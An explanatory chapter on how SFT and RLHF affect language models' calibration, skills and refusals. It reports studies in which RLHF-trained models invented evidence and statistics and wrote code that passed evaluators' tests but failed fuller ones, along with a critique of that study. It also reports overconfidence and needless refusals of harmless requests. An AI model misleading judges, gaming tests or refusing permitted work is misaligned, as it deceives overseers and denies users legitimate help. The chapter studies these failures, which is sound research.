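An assistant that is sometimes wrong is much easier to use if its confidence indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated assistant answers 100 questions about a company's markets with 70 per cent confidence in each answer, about 70 of the answers should be right.

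| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points. The assistant is overconfident, and the gap is largest, at 15 points, for the answers a reader is least likely to check.

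An assistant can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. This assistant got 73 answers right, so its calibration error would have been zero if it had given 73 per cent as its confidence every time. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so an assistant that always gives 73 per cent scores 0.5.

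### Preference tuning and calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the training that turned it into an assistant made its calibration worse. Calibration still differed widely between finished products. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, also from 2023, reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, 93 per cent of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

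The problem has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open base models with the assistants built from them, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average calibration error was about 6 points for the base models and 19 for the assistants. It rose to 22 when the researchers switched to the chat format people normally use. Accuracy improved by only about 5 points across both changes.

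These assistants had gone through several training stages, so the comparison cannot show which stage caused the problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with both SFT and DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This is direct evidence that preference tuning harms calibration, though it comes from a single line of models.

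Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why SFT should do less harm. Suppose a model answers a set of questions with two options each. It always gives one option a probability of 0.7, but that option is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model's average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. Pre-training and SFT both reduce this loss, so they tend to correct such an error if the model can easily learn the correction.

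Preference tuning applies no such pressure. When a calibrated SFT model gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent, it is right 70 per cent of the time on such questions. If the reward model scores that answer 0.5 higher than the alternative whether or not it is correct, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gives it a probability of about 95 per cent. The model is now about 25 percentage points overconfident, though no less accurate. The narrowing of answers described in the previous section has the same effect, since a model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples looks completely certain.

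An experiment at Amazon supports this explanation. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen assistant by SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. SFT cut its average calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 points and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so SFT may improve the reliability of its confidence much less on unfamiliar questions.

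Damage to calibration is common but not inevitable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen3 assistants of several sizes were better calibrated than their base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for two models in the same family, and differences in questions or prompts may explain the conflict. Xie and colleagues tested several finished assistants before training them further. One of these, a GLM-4 model, had calibration errors below 4 points on three of the seven tasks, but 31.5 points on trivia questions without a supporting text. Good calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

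In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models that reasoned in writing before answering mathematics problems were often underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much lower than its accuracy.

### Asking for confidence, and rewarding it

Most readers never see a model's probabilities, but they can ask the assistant how sure it is. Tian and others found in 2023 that assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that asking did not close the gap with base models. When they asked for a percentage, the average error was 61 points for assistants in the chat format and 39 for base models. Both figures are high partly because each model had to rate all four options, including the three wrong ones.

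The same models were also less confident in an answer when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as their own, and the error in their stated percentages fell by 18 points on average. A reader can use this by pasting a claim from a report into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right, without giving an opinion on it.

Developers can also adjust the probabilities after training. One method compares an assistant with a base model on questions where both give the same answer, then finds the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's. With two options, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 95 per cent to 81 per cent without changing which answer ranks first. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that this cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points, and that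 of a Llama model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2 to 5.4. *SupportCal* (2026) improves on the method by also using some of the questions on which the two models disagree. Neither method needs questions with known answers, but both work on choices between fixed options, which are rare in a market report.

A better reward would prevent the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others showing that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. Many tests also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would then average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4,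 and admitting doubt would be better.

The Brier score goes further by scoring the confidence itself. If a model states a confidence f and is right with probability p, its average penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is smallest when f = p. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70 per cent, and 0.27 if it states 95. Overstating its confidence therefore costs it reward, whereas a labeler might have preferred the surer tone.

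Training like this seems to work when a program can check the answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a model trained to state calibrated confidence gave low confidence for most of its remaining errors and reasoned no less accurately than before. Forecasts and strategic advice are harder because nobody knows the right answer during training.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable mistakes if its confidence never affects what it writes. For example, a report with 20 claims marked "60 per cent likely" can be perfectly calibrated and contain eight false claims. Xie and colleagues used a model's confidence to decide when to search, having it look up documents only when it was unsure. On trivia questions, this gave 95 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy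 with 58 per cent of the searches.

A company can build its own version of the table above from 100 past questions whose answers it now knows. Until it does, staff should treat "95 per cent confident" as part of the assistant's writing style, though the figure may still help them decide which claims to check first.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A model might also earn a higher reward by arguing more persuasively for wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

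In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students who knew the language had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test inputs. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the SFT model or the model after PPO.

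For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple inputs. All three kinds of training raised approval but barely changed accuracy.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, SFT to PPO | Wrong answers that judges approved, SFT to PPO |
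|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The judges worked at least as hard on the PPO model's answers as on the SFT model's. They used the full three minutes on both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the SFT model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its own conclusion. The PPO model's arguments were more consistent, and one judge gave the made-up statistics in one of them as the reason for agreeing. The PPO model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the judges' own tests. One passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of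 the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and judges approved wrong answers far less often than after ordinary training, so the flawed reward was a large part of the cause. A detector based on a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write bad code, but it did little better than chance here.

#### The missing passages

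The main objection is that the models lacked necessary information during training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The policy could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to identify correct answers, so it could reward little except a plausible argument.

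A rerun of the reading experiment with the general reward model gave both models the full story, used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. Another run tested whether the full story mattered by keeping the newer model but cutting the stories again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original experiment, so the original result also depended on other details.

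The original researchers told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. But their paper presents the training as standard practice and does not mention these limits. The rerun greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but does not settle the matter. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, test the specific reward model, or rerun the programming experiment, where the program had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

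A company could still reproduce the human results by accident. Suppose an assistant writes market reports from a few extracts, and managers who never open the sources rate them. Much as in the original experiment, the assistant lacks the information it needs to write accurately, and the raters can't tell which reports are accurate. The company can address this fault, which the rerun exposed, by giving the assistant the full documents and giving at least some raters the same documents and the time to use them.

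Readers should also pick the claims they check at random. People naturally check the claims that look weak, but in these experiments training made errors less likely to look weak. If 4 of a report's 40 claims are false, checking 10 at random against their sources has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim, however persuasive the report is.

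## Lost skills and needless refusals

SFT and RLHF can make a model better at writing letters but worse at translating French. Researchers call this loss of ability the alignment tax. The same training can also make an assistant refuse ordinary requests that it could carry out.

### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public language tasks. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP contains questions that involve counting or comparing figures in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of several endings best continues a text. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of right answers, and the others measure overlap with a reference text.

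| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | Plain PPO | PPO with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 below on translation. Mixing pre-training text into PPO training (PPO-ptx) recovered all of the SQuAD loss and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. It also raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

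The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples, and SQuAD scores stayed about 4 points below GPT-3's. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and PPO-ptx 15.2. SFT alone was enough to produce nearly the whole loss, and the pre-training text did little to reverse it.

Some of that DROP loss probably comes from a change in the form of the answers. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "25 to 44 age group", it loses a quarter of the marks for two harmless words. Worked examples show the model how short an answer should be, and the SFT model did as well as GPT-3 when it was given them. The SQuAD and translation losses under plain PPO are harder to explain this way, because they remained large even with examples.

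The repair barely changed labelers' preferences, so it preserved most of what RLHF was meant to achieve, though it roughly doubled the training time. Plain PPO, without the repair, also improved performance on some tasks. For example, it raised the score from 61.4 to 71.1 on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

### Why training on one task can damage another

A network uses the same parameters for letters, translation and arithmetic. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest. A training step of size η moves the parameters by −ηg. If h is the gradient of the loss on some other task, that loss changes by approximately

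−η (g · h)

The other task improves when g and h point in similar directions, because their product is positive, and gets worse when they point in opposing directions. The SFT and RLHF objectives contain no term for tasks absent from their prompts, so they don't prevent a step that improves letters from damaging translation. Pre-training text supplies such a term for a very wide range of tasks.

The KL penalty is a poor substitute because it measures changes only in answers to the training prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues raised its weight to 100 times the usual value on their smallest model, the reward fell sharply and the performance losses on SQuAD and DROP persisted.

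SFT can harm performance on earlier tasks even when the example answers are flawless. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple model that chooses a single token and finds that SFT also fits the style of the examples. Learning to prefer one correct wording over another can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards all correct wordings equally avoids this in the idealised case. The proof does not cover long answers or networks with many layers.

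### Rewards that suit the question

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (February 2024), Kim and Seo measured how the choice of reward affects the alignment tax. They trained one SFT model with PPO against several rewards and tested the resulting models on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with reference answers.

| Training | Win rate on general requests (%) | SuperNI score |
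|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| PPO, UltraRM reward model | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| PPO, Starling reward model | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| PPO, reward for length only | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| PPO, reward depending on the type of question | 37.2 | 34.9 |

The Starling reward model produced the best-liked answers but halved the SuperNI score. The last reward used a separate formula for each type of question. It rewarded long, relevant, non-repetitive answers to open-ended questions, and similarity to a reference answer for questions with a fixed answer. This reward preserved the full SuperNI score and raised the win rate by 14 points.

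When Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random, the SuperNI score fell to 28.4, so matching the reward to the question mattered. But the successful reward also compared responses with reference answers, which the two reward models lacked. SuperNI also measures overlap with a reference answer, so a model that surrounds a correct one-word answer with a paragraph of text scores badly. A company that wants its assistant to return a product code will regard that as a real fault, even if the response contains the right code.

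Later evidence shows losses on some tests and gains on others. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work in which base models beat their trained versions on reasoning tests. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) finds that reasoning models beat their base versions at recalling structured knowledge. In the Olmo 3 results given earlier, mathematics improved at each stage after SFT. Olmo's developers trained on mathematics, whereas InstructGPT's customers rarely asked for French translation, so the skills most at risk are probably those that training leaves out.

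### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

Several teams have recently compared SFT and reinforcement learning on already-trained assistants. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They ran each method with many settings and compared the best results. Reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older skills.

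Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes to the model's answers. Suppose an assistant that sorts complaints answers one of them with "refund" with probability 0.6, "refund due" with 0.1 and "no refund" with 0.3, and either of the first two is correct. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer needs only to remove the wrong one, which leaves the others at 0.86 and 0.14. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. If the company's SFT examples always say "refund due", SFT pushes that answer towards a probability of 1, where the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Both models are now always right, but SFT has moved more than six times as far from the original because it also fixes the wording.

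Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always pass. In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the parameter change accounted for at most 58 per cent. For language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

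The algorithm seems to matter less than the data. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, training on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, also preserved old skills.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took their SFT answers from a larger Llama model and used GRPO for the reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant. A loss is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests, and a negative loss is an improvement.

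| Task trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

SFT on arithmetic puzzles also made the Llama assistant worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, it won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 on general requests. It won none after SFT, but 42.0 per cent after GRPO on the same puzzles. Although customers would get worse replies either way, SFT may not have erased the underlying ability, since Chen and colleagues cite research in which a little retraining or a careful prompt restored forgotten skills.

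How well KL divergence predicts forgetting is less settled. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, and SFT runs that moved further from the original model did not always forget more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, SFT learned the new task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits the original model relied on.

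#### Why InstructGPT is different

These results seem to contradict InstructGPT, where plain PPO lost far more on SQuAD and translation than SFT did, but the rewards were different. Shenfeld and Chen used automatic checks, so an assistant that gets every answer right has nothing further to gain. A reward model's score can almost always be raised a little through greater length or a warmer tone, so training keeps changing the policy. This would explain the conflicting results, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of reward directly. The finding that RL forgets less is therefore well supported for verifiable rewards but only weakly for RLHF.

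### Fine-tuning a finished assistant on company data

Training a purchased assistant on 5,000 of a firm's own letters is much like Chen's SFT runs. The letters may be excellent, but people wrote them, and many contain wording the assistant would never have produced. The assistant could learn the house style but get worse at following instructions, which is not worth it if a paragraph of style guidance in the prompt would have worked nearly as well.

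If training is necessary, the evidence favours examples close to what the assistant already writes. Staff could let it draft replies, correct or reject the bad ones, and train it on those that remain. Chen and colleagues found that collecting the model's own correct answers once, at the start, did not prevent forgetting. Collecting a new set before each pass through the data resulted in mild or no forgetting, and was much more efficient than full reinforcement learning. However, each new set has to be checked. A program can check arithmetic, but checking tone requires staff time or an AI judge, which has its own biases.

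Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, also reduced forgetting in these experiments. However, the model then performed worse on the new task, even after more passes through the data.

Another option is replay, which mixes material from the assistant's earlier training into the new data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay for a model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The developers combined some of NVIDIA's published training examples with new answers from the unmodified Nemotron model. Most vendors do not publish their training data, but if the vendor's terms allow it, a firm can still generate answers with the original assistant and train on them alongside its letters.

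### Averaging the weights

A model's parameters are also called its weights, and a developer can average two versions of a model number by number. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where α is between 0 and 1. This requires no further training, so a developer can try several values of α in an afternoon.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared averaging with other remedies on a 3-billion-parameter model. The main RLHF method was repeated fine-tuning on best-of-N answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. Early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters all reduced the loss of skills but also reduced the reward. Averaging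 gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison.

Averaging also did better than replaying pre-training text on two of three kinds of test, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, though this was still only about 0.01 per cent of the pre-training collection. The result is somewhat at odds with InstructGPT's success with pre-training text, but the models, the RLHF methods and the amounts of text all differed.

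The researchers then used different values of α for different parts of the network. On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate rose from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 805 prompts. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment tax remains. They recommend an α of 0.2, which by their formula gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight, so a developer should check that the behaviour improved by RLHF is still there.

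A firm can average the weights of its own fine-tuned model with those of the original in the same way. The firm needs access to both sets of weights, so the method doesn't work for assistants available only through a vendor's service.

### How assistants learn to refuse too much

RLHF does not produce refusals unless someone rewards them, and Ouyang and colleagues left rewarding them to later work. When they asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of tips. Developers have since added safety data to both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but that data can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

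The safety examples in SFT pair harmful requests with polite refusals. A model can fit them by learning to recognise what a request is for, or by learning to refuse prompts that contain words such as "threaten", "weapon" or "break in". If 95 per cent of the training prompts that mention a threat are harmful, refusing all of them is right 95 per cent of the time. In a debt-collection department, where perhaps one such request in 200 is harmful, refusing all of them is wrong 99.5 per cent of the time.

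A manager might ask for a final demand to a customer who is ninety days overdue, with a warning of legal action, which is a threat but a lawful one in most places. Someone might also ask for a list of ways an intruder could enter the office after hours, to use as a security checklist, and that looks much like a burglar's question. These requests are harmless because of their purpose, which the wording may not reveal.

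Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary instruction data made a Llama model much safer. Adding too many made it refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. This is direct evidence that SFT alone can cause needless refusals.

Preference comparisons can make needless refusals more common. When a labeler sees two replies to a harmful request, the evasive one is often the safer choice, and the reward model may learn to score evasive replies highly in general. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the company's own early assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and traces this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasion.

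As with sycophancy, a small error in the reward is enough to make needless refusals much more common. If the SFT model refuses to write the demand letter 5 per cent of the time and a refusal scores 0.5 higher than the letter, the ideal policy at β = 0.25 refuses 28 per cent of the time.

### Measuring needless refusals

Janiak and colleagues adopt two rates used to test password and login systems. The false rejection rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The false acceptance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers. A developer has to report both, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect false acceptance rate. The overall safety score that Janiak and colleagues use combines these rates with a general rating for harmlessness, so a model that refuses too many harmless prompts could get the same score as one that answers too many harmful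 ones.

The first widely used test of needless refusal was XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts outright with its standard system prompt and 14 per cent without it. More than half of its refusals therefore depended on a written instruction to be safe, which anyone running the model could easily change.

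OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts that a language model generated to sound harmful without being so. The tested models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most of the safer models had apparently become more cautious overall, and few had become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

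Both tests are public and old enough that developers may have trained on them, and rates for Llama 2 are a poor guide to an assistant sold in 2026. A company learns more by testing the assistant on 100 of its own awkward but legitimate requests. Even if the assistant refuses none of them, its true refusal rate on such requests could be as high as 3 per cent. Staff should also mark partial refusals, such as a demand letter that leaves out the demand.

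### Remedies and what they trade away

The most direct remedy for needless refusals is to pair each harmful training prompt with a harmless one that uses similar words, and to answer the harmless one in full. The model then has to learn more than which words appear in harmful prompts. Preference pairs can also reduce needless refusals by marking them as the losing answer, and Cohere found preference tuning useful mainly for this. The risk is that a model trained to give people the benefit of the doubt will sometimes help a burglar who describes his plan as a security checklist.

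Developers can also write rules for when the model should refuse and reward it for following them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI's researchers report that this method scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against usefulness, while ordinary human feedback scored 91.7. Rules are quicker to revise than a set of comparisons, but their quality depends on which cases their writers anticipated.

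A model may be able to give partial help instead of full help or a refusal. OpenAI's 2025 paper on "safe completions" describes training a model based on whether its answer is safe, rather than whether the request looks suspicious. When asked about break-ins, a model trained this way could recommend locks and lighting without explaining how to defeat an alarm. Janiak and colleagues measure whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers an acceptable alternative, a related quality they call proactivity. Partial help is harder to grade than a refusal, and users may not notice that something they needed is missing.

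A company that cannot retrain its assistant can explain the setting in the system prompt, for example by stating that the assistant drafts lawful demands for a licensed collection agency. This costs almost nothing. A false description works too, so the company should control who can edit the prompt.

Fine-tuning on company data can also reduce refusals by weakening a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this happened to finished assistants even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. A model that no longer refuses to write demand letters may also have stopped refusing harmful requests. To find out, the firm has to test it on harmful requests before and after the training.
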